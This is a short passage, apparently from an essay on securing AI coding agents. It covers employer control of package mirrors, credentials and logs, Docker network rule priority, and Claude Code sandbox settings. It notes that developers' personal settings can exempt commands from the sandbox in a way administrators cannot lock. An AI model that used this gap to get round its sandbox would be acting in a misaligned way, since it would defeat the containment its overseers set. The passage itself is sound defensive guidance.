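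Employers should supply the package mirror, decide which credentials agents may use, and keep the logs. They also need settings that developers and repositories cannot override. Docker gives an organisation's network rules priority over local ones. In Claude Code, an administrator can require the sandbox and prevent developers from adding domains. Developers can still exempt commands from the sandbox in their personal settings, because administrators cannot lock the list of exempt commands in the same way. An employer that needs a firm boundary would have to run the whole harness in a container or virtual machine that the developer's settings cannot change.

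Users still have to decide, for each task, whether the project needs access to another host and whether to accept the agent's changes. A default configuration can make those decisions easier by showing the exact destination and the changed files, and by asking rarely enough that users still read the questions.
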